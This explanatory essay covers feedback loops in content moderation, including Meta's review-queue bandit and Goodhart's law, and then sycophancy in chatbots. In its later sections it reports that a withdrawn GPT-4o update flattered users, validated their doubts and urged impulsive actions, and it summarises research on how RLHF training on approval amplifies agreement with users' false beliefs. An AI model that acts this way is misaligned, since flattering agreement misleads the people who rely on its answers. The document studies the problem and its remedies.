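To find each weight, the system chose the β that made βx fit the reviewers' severities with the smallest squared error. The solution is

β = Σxy / Σx²,

where the sums cover the reviewed posts whose scores fall in the range. Suppose reviewers have seen three posts with scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and given them severities of 0, 3 and 4.

- Σxy = 0.8 × 0 + 0.9 × 3 + 1.0 × 4 = 6.7
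- Σx² = 0.64 + 0.81 + 1.00 = 2.45
- β = 6.7 / 2.45 = 2.73

A reviewer then finds that a fourth post, with a score of 0.9, is harmless. It adds nothing to the upper sum and 0.81 to the lower one, so the weight falls to 6.7 / 3.26 = 2.06. The system only had to store the two sums and add each new review to them. It no longer had to look up tens of thousands of old reviews for each update, which made updating every five minutes practical.

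Old reviews also counted for less. Meta multiplied each review's contribution to both sums by γ^h, where h is the number of hours since the post arrived and γ is a number slightly below 1. It did not publish its value. With γ = 0.99, a review would lose half its influence in about 69 hours. If the first three reviews have lost half of theirs when the harmless post arrives, the weight becomes

3.35 / (1.225 + 0.81) = 1.65.

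This is exactly the weight that two harmless posts would have produced without discounting. Beyond a certain age, the system dropped reviews altogether.

Faster discounting lets the weights follow new slang or a new rule sooner, but it bases each weight on less data. With γ = 0.99, the system in effect uses about 100 hours of reviews, and with γ = 0.90 only about 10. If reviewers see two posts an hour in some range of scores, that gives about 200 reviews or 20, and a few unusual posts among 20 can noticeably change the weight. Meta chose its discount by testing different values in a simulator that used the last 30 days of data.

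### Why some reviews are for learning

A review can lead to the removal of a harmful post, and it also shows how reliable the risk models are. The system gets this information about reliability only from posts that it sends to reviewers, which is known as the selective labels problem.

Suppose engineers add a new rule, and 30% of the posts it flags are violations. The chance that the first three posts reviewed are all harmless is 0.7³, or about 34%, and in that case the rule's weight would be zero. If the system always chose the posts with the highest estimated severity, it would never send another post to review because of this rule, so about a third of such rules would stay at zero.

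Statisticians call a problem like this a bandit problem, after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine whose payout a gambler can learn only by playing. A good strategy has to spend some plays on machines that look poor but that the gambler has hardly tried. Meta did this with an upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus u to each weight:

u = σ √(log(1/δ) / Σx²).

Here σ is the typical error of the severity estimates, and δ is the accepted chance that the true weight lies above the bound. The bonus shrinks as reviews accumulate, because each one adds to Σx². The table compares the new rule, after the three reviews in the worked example, with an established risk model that has a hundred times as much data. Both use σ = 1.5 and δ = 0.05.

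| | New rule | Established risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Σx² | 2.45 | 245 |
| Weight from past reviews | 2.73 | 3.00 |
| Bonus | 1.66 | 0.17 |
| Weight with bonus | 4.39 | 3.17 |
| Estimated severity at a score of 0.9 | 3.95 | 2.85 |

The new rule's post goes to a reviewer first, although the rule's weight from past reviews is lower than the established model's. If the next two posts also score 0.9 and turn out to be harmless, the rule has had a fair trial of two reviews. Its weight with the bonus then drops to 2.93, and the established model moves ahead.

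Discounting also helps the system recover from outdated weights. When discounting halves both sums, the weight stays the same, but the bonus grows by about 41% if σ does not change. A rule whose posts nobody has reviewed for a while therefore moves up again, so reviewers can discover that an old type of violation has returned.

This was useful for short-lived trends. After the 2021 European football championship final, people posted racist comments at Black players using emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Engineers quickly wrote a risk model that looked for those emojis in discussions of football. The system could learn the model's weight from the first reviews and lower it again when the trend ended, so the engineers did not have to guess it.

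However, the bandit's exploration cannot find posts that score zero on every risk model. The bonus is added to the weight, and the weight multiplies the score, so these posts stay at zero however large the bonus is. If people invent a slur that no risk model recognises, the operator needs a random audit sample or a user complaint to find it.

### Where users' behaviour enters

The weights depended on reviewers' severities, not on clicks or complaints. Users affected the ranking in another way, through the number of people a post was likely to reach. Meta ranked posts by what it called integrity value:

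integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity.

The constant kept severe violations with a small audience in the queue. *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues, 2020) describes how Meta predicted views from facts about the post and its author and from the growth in views so far. Meta used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as when one person's share leads to others.

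The system also accounted for how soon the views would come. Suppose two posts are equally severe. One will probably get 100,000 more views spread over a week, or about 600 an hour, and the other 20,000 in the next hour. The second should be reviewed first, because an hour's delay would let it get far more views. Meta therefore ranked posts by how fast their integrity value was changing.

When severity is multiplied by views, a mild violation with a huge audience can outrank a serious one. A post with a million predicted views and a severity of 1 gets a value of about a million, while a post with 1,000 predicted views and a severity of 4 gets about 4,000 plus four times the constant. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates a review queue that uses the logarithm of engagement to prevent a few viral posts from crowding out more hateful ones. If Meta had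 multiplied severity by the natural logarithm of views, the two posts would have scored 13.8 and 27.6, reversing their order. Which order is better depends on whether the operator wants to reduce how often people see violations or to catch the worst ones.

Users could also prompt a review by reporting a post. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) summarises earlier descriptions of Facebook's review system, in which a report was one of several events that created a review job. Sharing and reporting therefore influenced which posts reviewers labelled, but in the formula for β, the label always came from a reviewer.

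### The August 2021 test

Meta compared the bandit with WPIE in a live test from August 9 to 20, 2021, in markets including the Indonesian, German, Hindi and North American ones. Reviewers handled 963,908 items chosen by the bandit and 1,184,526 chosen by WPIE. With the same reviewer capacity, the bandit increased total integrity value by 13% (95% confidence interval: 0.9% to 25.2%).

The improvement is statistically significant, but its true size could be anywhere from negligible to twice the reported figure. The test also does not show how much of the improvement came from feedback, because the two systems differed in several ways. The bandit used many specialised risk models, updated their weights and explored. A third group with the same risk models and fixed weights would have separated the effect of specialisation from that of constant adjustment.

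Meta dropped three markets, Dari, Pashto and Urdu, partway through because of "world events", presumably the Taliban's capture of Kabul on August 15. The decision is understandable, but it removed the markets where content was probably changing fastest and where a system designed for rapid change most needed testing.

Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that WPIE would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match the bandit. At 2,000 hours per person, that is about 390 people, or less than 3% of Meta's reviewers. Because the most valuable posts come first in the queue, 3% more work is unlikely to add 13% more value, so the estimate probably covers only part of the workforce.

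Integrity value, the measure of the system's success, comes from the same reviewer severity ratings that train its weights. The test can therefore show that the bandit found more of what reviewers considered severe, but it would not reveal a mistake that the reviewers shared.

### When reviewers become more lenient

The formula for β does not distinguish between a drop in severity because posts became milder and one because reviewers became more lenient. Suppose the risk model for hate speech has a weight of 3.0 and the one for nudity has a weight of 2.5. A post that scores 0.9 on the hate speech model has an estimated severity of 2.70, and a post that scores 0.9 on the nudity model has an estimated severity of 2.25, so the hate speech post comes first. Then reviewers start to rate the severity of hate speech a quarter lower, while the posts and their scores stay the same.

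| Time since reviewers changed | Weight for hate speech | Hate speech post | Nudity post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 3.00 | 2.70 | 2.25 |
| 69 hours | 2.63 | 2.36 | 2.25 |
| 138 hours | 2.44 | 2.19 | 2.25 |
| Eventually | 2.25 | 2.03 | 2.25 |

With a steady flow of reviews and γ = 0.99, the order reverses in less than six days. Fewer hate speech posts then reach reviewers, and the people who wrote and reported them see only that Meta acts less often. This would be the right result if Meta had deliberately relaxed its policy, but if a new group of reviewers had misunderstood the policy, the system would have spread their mistake to posts they never saw. The bandit's data cannot distinguish the two cases, but relabelling an anchor set would.

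If reviewers become equally lenient about everything, all the weights fall by the same proportion and the order of the queue doesn't change. But total integrity value also falls, so managers might conclude that the system has become worse at finding violations.

The same applies if language models rate severity, because each weight then depends on how well the risk model predicts the language model's ratings.

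### When complaints replace reviewers

An operator could save a lot of money by using complaints as y, because complaints don't require a reviewer. They can concern any post that somebody has seen, so they also seem to solve the problem of selective labels. The table applies the same formula to two invented risk models, each with three posts that score 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0.

| | Attacks on a small minority | Criticism of a popular politician |
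|---|---|---|
| Severities from reviewers | 0, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Weight based on severity | 2.73 | 0 |
| Number of reports | 0, 0, 1 | 5, 8, 9 |
| Weight based on reports | 0.41 | 8.24 |

The politician's supporters report posts eagerly, and hardly anyone outside the minority sees the attacks on it. A system that learned from reports would therefore give a low weight to the risk model covering the minority and a very high weight to the one covering the politician. More data would only reinforce these weights, because they correctly predict who complains. Exploration does not help either, because it corrects for missing labels, and the problem here is that the labels measure the wrong thing.

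Relying on complaints would also weaken a risk model that works well. If the operator removes flagged posts within minutes, few people see them and almost nobody complains. Their severity would then appear close to zero, the weight would fall, and such posts would stay up longer until complaints returned. Reviewers' labels avoid this problem because a reviewer can recognise a violation that no user has seen.

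### Deciding when to ask a busy reviewer

Meta's bandit ranks posts for human review, whatever the review capacity. Other researchers have studied when software should decide a case and when it should defer to a person, given that each case sent to review delays the others.

Whether a moderation system should block a post automatically depends on how harmful a mistake would be. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) gives example rewards of 1 for publishing a harmless post, −0.5 for publishing a hateful one and 0.5 for blocking any post. With these values, blocking has a higher expected reward than publishing when the probability that a post is hateful exceeds one third. An operator that sets the rewards therefore implicitly sets a threshold for blocking.

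Lykouris and Weng start from the expected cost, r, of the better automatic decision. Suppose that leaving up a harmful post and removing a harmless one each cost 1 per period. If half of a certain type of text post are harmful, then either automatic decision has an expected cost of 0.5. If 95% of a certain type of video are harmful, removing them all costs only 0.05 per video. Reviewers are therefore more useful for the text posts, although the videos are more often harmful. Their rule sends a post to review if

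b × r × ℓ ≥ Q,

where ℓ is how long people will go on viewing the post, Q is the number of similar posts already waiting, and b is a constant. In one of their simulations, b is about 0.007, and ℓ is 10,000 periods for text and 1,000 for videos. If the system knows the costs, it accepts text posts until about 35 are waiting, but a video only if no other video is waiting. When reviewers fall behind, Q rises and the rule becomes stricter, whereas a fixed threshold would let the queue grow.

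A system that does not know r has to learn it from reviews. Lykouris and Weng show that an optimistic estimate like the one in Meta's bandit is not always enough. In their simulation, the system assumes the highest possible cost, 1, for videos that nobody has reviewed, and so lets at most eight of them wait for review at a time. Reviewers always take the next post from the longer queue, which is always the text queue because text posts arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. In 100,000 periods, no reviewer sees a video, so the system gets no labels for videos and leaves them all up, although 95% are harmful.

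Their solution is to reserve one place at the front of the queue for a post of a type the system cannot yet classify with confidence. In the same simulation, this was enough to show early on that the videos were harmful. Meta's published formula may be less prone to this failure because it has no upper limit on the bonus. But if a new risk model flags posts with very few predicted views, it could still be a long time before anyone reviews one of them.

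Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can answer a question or pass it to a queue of experts. Their method compares the expected cost of a wrong answer with the cost of an expert's time plus the extra waiting it causes. In their main experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, an expert review costs 0.25, each waiting question costs 0.03 per round, and the experts complete a review in 35% of rounds. Even with an empty queue, the best policy never defers an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right, since

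1 − (0.25 + 0.65 × 0.03 / 0.35) = 0.694.

As the queue grows, this limit falls. The system gets a label only when it defers to a person, so it has to avoid trusting the model too soon. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which sends uncertain cases to people. Without it, the system sometimes overrated the model after a few lucky answers and stopped collecting the labels that would have corrected the mistake. Meta used an optimistic estimate of severity, which also sends uncertain cases to people.

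Trusting the model's confidence was also risky. When all 20 of one model's attempts at a medical exam question agreed, the answer was right only 79% of the time. A policy that treated such agreement as certainty had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best learning method. On mathematics questions, where agreement predicted correctness better, the same policy was often competitive.

These results do not cover label drift, because both papers assume that reviewers are always right and that the accuracy or harmfulness of each type of item stays constant. Meta's discounting was a practical response to the changes that the theory leaves out, but it had no comparable guarantee.

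### Learning from decisions that turned out wrong

A company may record whether each automatic decision turned out to be right but never learn what the correct decision would have been. A common response is to train the model again on the successes and discard the failures. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, tested a method that uses both. If p is the probability that the model gave to its chosen option, and r is 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong, training reduces

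(r − p)².

Suppose a model classifies posts as harassment, hate speech, spam or harmless, and chooses harassment for one post with probability 0.7. If a reviewer says only that this is wrong, the loss is 0.49, and training lowers the probability of harassment for similar posts, whereas a model trained only on correct choices would learn nothing from this post.

Yuan used small language models to sort bank customers' messages and recognise emotions in text. The table shows results after 5,000 logged decisions by the smaller of two models.

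| Accuracy | Bank messages | Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the log | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Trained on successes only | 90.5% | 61.5% |
| Trained on successes and failures | 93.1% | 82.7% |
| Trained on the full correct labels | 94.6% | 87.1% |

Failures helped most where the original model was often wrong, because there were more of them to learn from. Training on failures also made the model less overconfident. The model trained only on successes was right on 94.2% of the bank messages that it answered with at least 95% confidence. In one run, the model that also learned from failures was right on 98.6% of the messages it answered with that much confidence, though there were fewer of them.

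If feedback is sometimes wrong, the model learns the wrong probabilities. When Yuan reversed a random 20% of the outcomes, calibration error on the bank messages rose to 16.4%. The expected feedback is then 0.2 + 0.6 × the true probability, the same relation as for annotators who make random slips. Solving for the true probability reduced the error to 5.1%, but this correction requires a known error rate that is the same for all items. It would not remove the influence of complaints from an organised group, because these are not random errors.

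Yuan simulated the feedback from known labels and did not test moderation. The method would help less with a simple choice between "violation" and "harmless", because learning that one answer is wrong reveals the other. Most posts left up never produce an outcome, which is the harder problem in moderation because the method needs an outcome for every logged decision. An operator would still have to send some of those posts to reviewers.

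### Steering the platform as a whole

In all of these designs, feedback concerns individual items. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses feedback about the state of the whole platform. Its simulated moderator is designed to keep average harmfulness below a limit while keeping users' activity and engagement close to what they would be without moderation. For each post, it can do nothing, warn the user, demote the post, remove it or ban the user.

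Two of the moderators in the study use control theory. A model predictive controller estimates how each action would affect the platform over the next 50 time steps, acts, and then plans again from the new state. A PID controller responds to the current distance from the targets, the accumulated distance, and how fast the distance is changing. The researchers ran the simulation ten times, each with 10,000 users and 100 time steps. In one scenario, users temporarily became much more harmful, as they might during a bitter election. The losses below combine the distances from the three targets with a penalty for actions that are too harsh or too mild for the post.

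| Moderator | Normal conditions | Surge of harmful posts |
|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.621 | 1.565 |
| Removal above a fixed threshold | 0.677 | 1.298 |
| Removal above a threshold that adapts to average harmfulness | 0.625 | 1.310 |
| Action chosen by the severity of each post | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| Model predictive controller | 0.080 | 0.912 |
| PID controller | 0.065 | 0.661 |

Feedback alone made little difference. The adaptive threshold hardly improved on the fixed one in normal conditions and was slightly worse during the surge, because removal was still the only action it could take. The two controllers did better by using milder actions early and keeping more users active.

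The ranking depends heavily on what the researchers counted as success. They set the targets for activity and engagement at the levels of an unmoderated platform, so every removal that silenced a harmful user counted as a loss. This is why, in normal conditions, removing the most harmful posts scored worse than doing nothing. They also assumed that each removal permanently reduced a user's activity by an average of 20%, which makes frequent removals score especially badly. Tessa and colleagues acknowledge that such targets are value judgements and do not claim to have found the right ones.

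A real controller would also have to measure harmfulness with a classifier. If users adopt slang that the classifier misses, measured harmfulness falls, so a moderator with an adaptive threshold raises the threshold and removes less. The platform would appear to the operator to be safely within its target, even though users were seeing more abuse than before.

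## What goes wrong when the proxy becomes the target

Adjusting a moderation system to improve a proxy is riskier than using the proxy as a clue about where harm is, because there are usually easier ways to improve the proxy than to reduce the harm.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people try to use them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens, and several can occur at once.

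Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in the proxy. Suppose engineers test 20 equally good versions of a classifier on the same audit sample. The best result will be about 1.9 standard errors above the average because the version with the highest score is also the luckiest. Testing that version on a fresh sample removes this bias. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this effect occurs with every imperfect proxy, although when errors are normally distributed, a higher score still means a better result on average.

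With other kinds of error, optimizing the proxy harder can make results worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that whether this happens depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is extremely large. Suppose the proxy is the number of reports on a post, and 1 in 100 viewers reports a violation while 1 in 10,000 reports a harmless post. A violation with 2,000 viewers then gets about 20 reports, and a celebrity's harmless post with 10 million viewers gets about 1,000. If reviewers usually remove violations before 20,000 people have seen them, few violations collect more than 200 reports. An operator that removed only posts with more than 200 reports, to be careful, would therefore remove mostly popular, harmless ones.

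In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds under ordinary conditions fails at the extremes. Among typical discussion groups, those with fewer reports may well contain less abuse. But a group may have no reports because everyone who would have objected has left. An operator that rewarded moderators for low report counts would end up rewarding those who run some of the worst groups.

In causal Goodhart, the operator changes the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. Facebook publishes a proactive rate, the share of removed content that it found before any user reported it. If software finds 900 hateful posts and user reports lead reviewers to another 100, the rate is 90%. If reviewers then handle only half as many reports, the rate rises to about 95%, although the software is no better. PYMNTS's *Can AI Police Facebook?*, which summarises a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation,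 reports that Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes made its AI look more successful. Facebook (2021) replied that it also publishes prevalence, so that people can judge it on how much hate speech users see. It put prevalence at about 5 in every 10,000 views, down by almost half in nine months. Prevalence is a good second metric here because neglecting complaints would not lower it and might raise it.

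Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with a different goal. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes an algorithm for demoting "hate bait", posts that break no rule but provoke a flood of hateful comments. Facebook used it in groups but not on pages. According to two people familiar with the discussions, the company's policy team had found that a wider launch would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed that and argued that people could reduce a page's reach by filling it with toxic comments. Rosen's worry is sound, whatever the real reason was. Before the launch, hateful comments are evidence about the post, but afterwards some of them would come from people who want the page demoted.

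### Fewer complaints, more errors

A target can go wrong even if nobody cheats. Suppose an operator wants to reduce complaints, measured as appeals against removals plus reports of content that is still up. It tries a looser policy, which requires a higher score to remove a post. Users appeal 30% of wrongful removals and report 2% of missed violations.

| | Old threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
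| Wrongful removals | 100 | 40 |
| Missed violations | 400 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 30 | 12 |
| Reports | 8 | 20 |
| All complaints | 38 | 32 |
| All errors | 500 | 1,040 |

The looser threshold reduces complaints by 16% but more than doubles errors. A wrongful removal is 15 times as likely to produce a complaint as a missed violation (30% against 2%), so an operator that minimises complaints acts as if it were 15 times as bad. The looser threshold adds 600 missed violations and avoids 60 wrongful removals. That is ten for each removal avoided, which is fewer than 15, so the change counts as an improvement. A company that sincerely believed wrongful removals were 15 times as bad would be right to accept it. But here the ratio comes from how often people use two buttons, and nobody has defended it as a judgement about harm.

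The operator could correct the count by dividing the number of complaints of each kind by the rate at which users make them, which gives 12 / 0.30 + 20 / 0.02 = 1,040, the true number of errors. But the operator has to know those rates, and they change. If users lose faith in reporting and the report rate drops from 2% to 1%, an operator still using the old rate would estimate 540 errors, even though the true number is still 1,040.

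A random audit sample can find missed violations whether or not anyone complains about them. If the figures in the table describe 100,000 posts, a random sample of 5,000 would contain about 20 missed violations under the old threshold and about 50 under the looser one. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes one such change. Meta had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. It then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off some that made too many errors, and sometimes required several layers of review. By the end of March, mistakes in the United States had halved, and fewer people appealed or had their posts restored. Prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation, but violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07%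 of views to about 0.09%. Meta attributed this rise partly to more sharing of such content and partly to its effort to reduce mistakes.

SMEX, a digital rights organisation, objects that the number of mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. This is a fair criticism of a count, because a company that removed nothing would make no wrongful removals. Precision is harder to improve this way. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts both at around 91–92% by the middle of 2026. But an operator can still raise precision by removing only the most obvious violations, so an outsider needs to see precision and prevalence together.

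Both measures rely on people who label samples, and how those people label can change too. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported higher prevalence of nudity and violent content on both services, and said this was largely because it had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. In the next quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% for the same reason. This apparent increase of about half, with no known change in what people saw, was larger than the increase in violent content that followed the looser thresholds. Random sampling gives the operator a representative set of posts, but the operator still needs an anchor set to find out whether its labellers have changed their standards.

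### Two proxies in conflict at Facebook

In November 2020, a Facebook team internally shared the results of experiments named "P(Bad for the World)". The team had surveyed users about whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that reached many people. Roose and colleagues report that the team then trained a classifier to predict this answer and demoted the posts it rated most likely to get that answer.

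The classifier made objectionable posts less visible, but sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook, also fell. Executives followed this number closely. An internal summary called the results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions" and said that this had motivated a different approach. In another experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but neither sessions nor time spent fell, and Facebook approved this version.

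A spokesman said that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may be true, but sessions clearly limited what the team could do. Suppose strong demotion cuts views of objectionable posts by 30% and sessions by 0.5%, while weak demotion cuts those views by 10% and leaves sessions unchanged. A company that accepts no loss of sessions in effect gives them unlimited weight, so it will choose weak demotion even if strong demotion would cut those views by 90%.

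Neither number was enough to tell which version was better for people. Someone who opens Facebook less often may find it duller or may have stopped going back to an argument. Someone who calls a post bad for the world may be objecting to a lie or to accurate news about a disaster. Careful labels on the demoted posts would have made the survey easier to interpret by showing how many were false or hateful, but managers would still have had to decide how many visits to give up for a cleaner feed. Facebook had just made such a decision days after the US election, when Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a secret score for the quality of news publishers. Mainstream outlets then became more visible. Rosen said the company had always meant this change to be temporary.

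A long-running holdout group can at least show whether a loss of visits lasts. The operator leaves a random group of users without the new feature for a year or more and compares them with everybody else. In the two-year Facebook test described earlier, users shown more clickbait were more active after a month but less active by the end, so a test of a few weeks would have made the worse feed look better. The operator has to count everyone it assigned to each group, including people who have since left, or the feed that drives people away will seem to have the most loyal users.

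Holdouts also have drawbacks. If a feature protects people, the operator knowingly withholds that protection from the holdout group. Members of the group still see posts by people outside it, who may write differently because of the feature, so the comparison can understate the effect. The results may come too late to be useful, since after two years the language, the rules and the classifier will have changed.

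### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and each signal has a weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes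 favour agreeable answers. This signal and the other changes in the update had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how a small change can tip the balance.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
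| Thumbs signal | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Total with 20% weight on thumbs | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Total with 50% weight on thumbs | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer outscores the honest one when the thumbs signal has more than 40% of the weight. Capping every signal at 30% would prevent this if no other signal favoured flattery. But suppose the operator adds a second signal with the same bias, such as users' choices between two answers shown side by side. Each signal is within the cap, but together they have 60% of the weight, and the flattering answer scores 0.78 against 0.68 for the honest one. The cap therefore has to apply to the combined weight of all signals that share a bias, so somebody has to identify the shared bias first.

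Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users, which suggested that they liked the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The release process included no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results, and it released the update on the strength of those results.

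The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI says that such trials rely on measures like thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If a model has been trained for approval, higher approval in a trial shows that the training worked, whether the answers became better or merely more flattering. A second metric is useful only if it is kept out of the training signals. Keeping it out of the choice between candidate models also helps, since picking the version with the best score is another way of optimising it.

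The release was complete on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals had made the problem clear. These signals included user feedback, which had probably helped to cause the problem. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. A sycophancy test should catch the same fault if it recurs, but testers' impressions are still more likely to catch faults that nobody has thought to measure.

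OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar change in how developers train chatbots that give personal advice. They want developers to measure outcomes such as regret and progress towards a person's goals, because a rating at the end of one conversation misses harm that builds up over weeks. They acknowledge that developers seldom do this because such outcomes arrive late and it is hard to tell which answers caused them. For now it may be more practical to compare these outcomes between a holdout group and other users than to train on them.

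### When preference training amplifies agreement

OpenAI's account explains one incident but doesn't show that feedback causes sycophancy in general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the conditions under which it does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. Then the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

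Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original chatbot either agrees or corrects the user. In an idealised version of the training, Shapira and colleagues' result for this case amounts to

new odds of agreeing = old odds × m₁ / m₀.

Here r is an answer's reward, β now stands for how strongly the training favours reward, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over the corrections. If the chatbot agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more than every correction, training with β = 2 raises agreement to 54%, and β = 4 raises it to 76%. If every correction earns 0.5 more instead, β = 2 lowers agreement to 14%. If the chatbot never agrees with the false belief before training, its agreement rate stays at zero.

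Rare answers with very high rewards can have a large effect under strong training, because the formula averages exponentials. Suppose corrections always earn 0.5, while 99% of agreeing answers earn 0 and 1% earn 5. Corrections have the higher average reward. Under mild training (β = 0.5), agreement falls from 30% to 27%. Under strong training (β = 2), it rises to 97%, because the chatbot learns to write the few agreeing answers that earn 5. A developer who tested only mild training would have concluded that the reward model was safe.

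The reward model learns its bias from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. If it can represent people's preferences exactly, weak training increases agreement when the average log odds of preferring the agreeing answer are positive. Suppose people prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where the agreeing answer is outrageous. The log odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is about −0.09. The average reward is therefore slightly higher for correction, although a majority vote would favour agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

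To see how common such biases are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge like "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. With more answers to choose from, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Optimisation therefore magnified the reward's existing bias, which on most prompts favoured correcting the user.

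The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user when the user is wrong. In the example with a constant gap, the penalty would be 0.5, which exactly cancels the gap. They prove that this changes the trained chatbot as little as possible while keeping agreement from rising. But the training needs software that detects agreement, and that software is another proxy. The chatbot may learn to agree in ways the software misses, for example by framing the facts selectively.

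Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, doubt that people's preferences for agreement are strong enough to be the whole explanation. The researchers, most of them at Meta, graded how agreeable the answers were in three datasets of human comparisons. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

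Results varied widely between groups of raters, which the averages don't show. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote for the answer they like, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. This is broadly consistent with the theory, because amplification depends on the bias for a particular kind of prompt and can be strong for that kind even if the average bias is small. It also means that a developer can reduce the problem by choosing which raters to ask and how to ask them.

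Replacing people with a language model does not remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" required the judge to reward answers that avoid corrections even when the user is wrong. After 1,000 training steps, small chatbots trained with these instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained with opposite instructions and 37.9% for those trained with neutral ones. The 3-point gap between the first two groups had grown steadily from 0.3 points after ten steps, but it is small, and randomly chosen qualities gave gaps in both directions. Putting a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement more, by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without any training.

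### Where the comparison with classifiers breaks down

Operators of safety classifiers, like chatbot developers, combine imperfect signals, and giving a biased signal more weight makes the result more biased. The classifier in the last section learned from reports and came to favour the politician's supporters, much as a chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings comes to favour agreeable answers.

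A chatbot writes the text that people rate, so training can make it write whatever earns approval. A classifier cannot rewrite a post to attract fewer complaints. Its main effect is on which feedback the operator gets, because people cannot report a post that the system has removed or buried, and reviewers label only the posts it sends them. It influences what people write indirectly, as when users respell a word to get past it.

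Missing feedback and biased feedback need different remedies. For a classifier, a random audit sample recovers much of the missing feedback. A random sample of chatbot conversations would not correct for users' taste for flattery, because the sampled ratings would have the same bias as the rest. The developer needs people other than the user who asked the question to check whether the answers are true.

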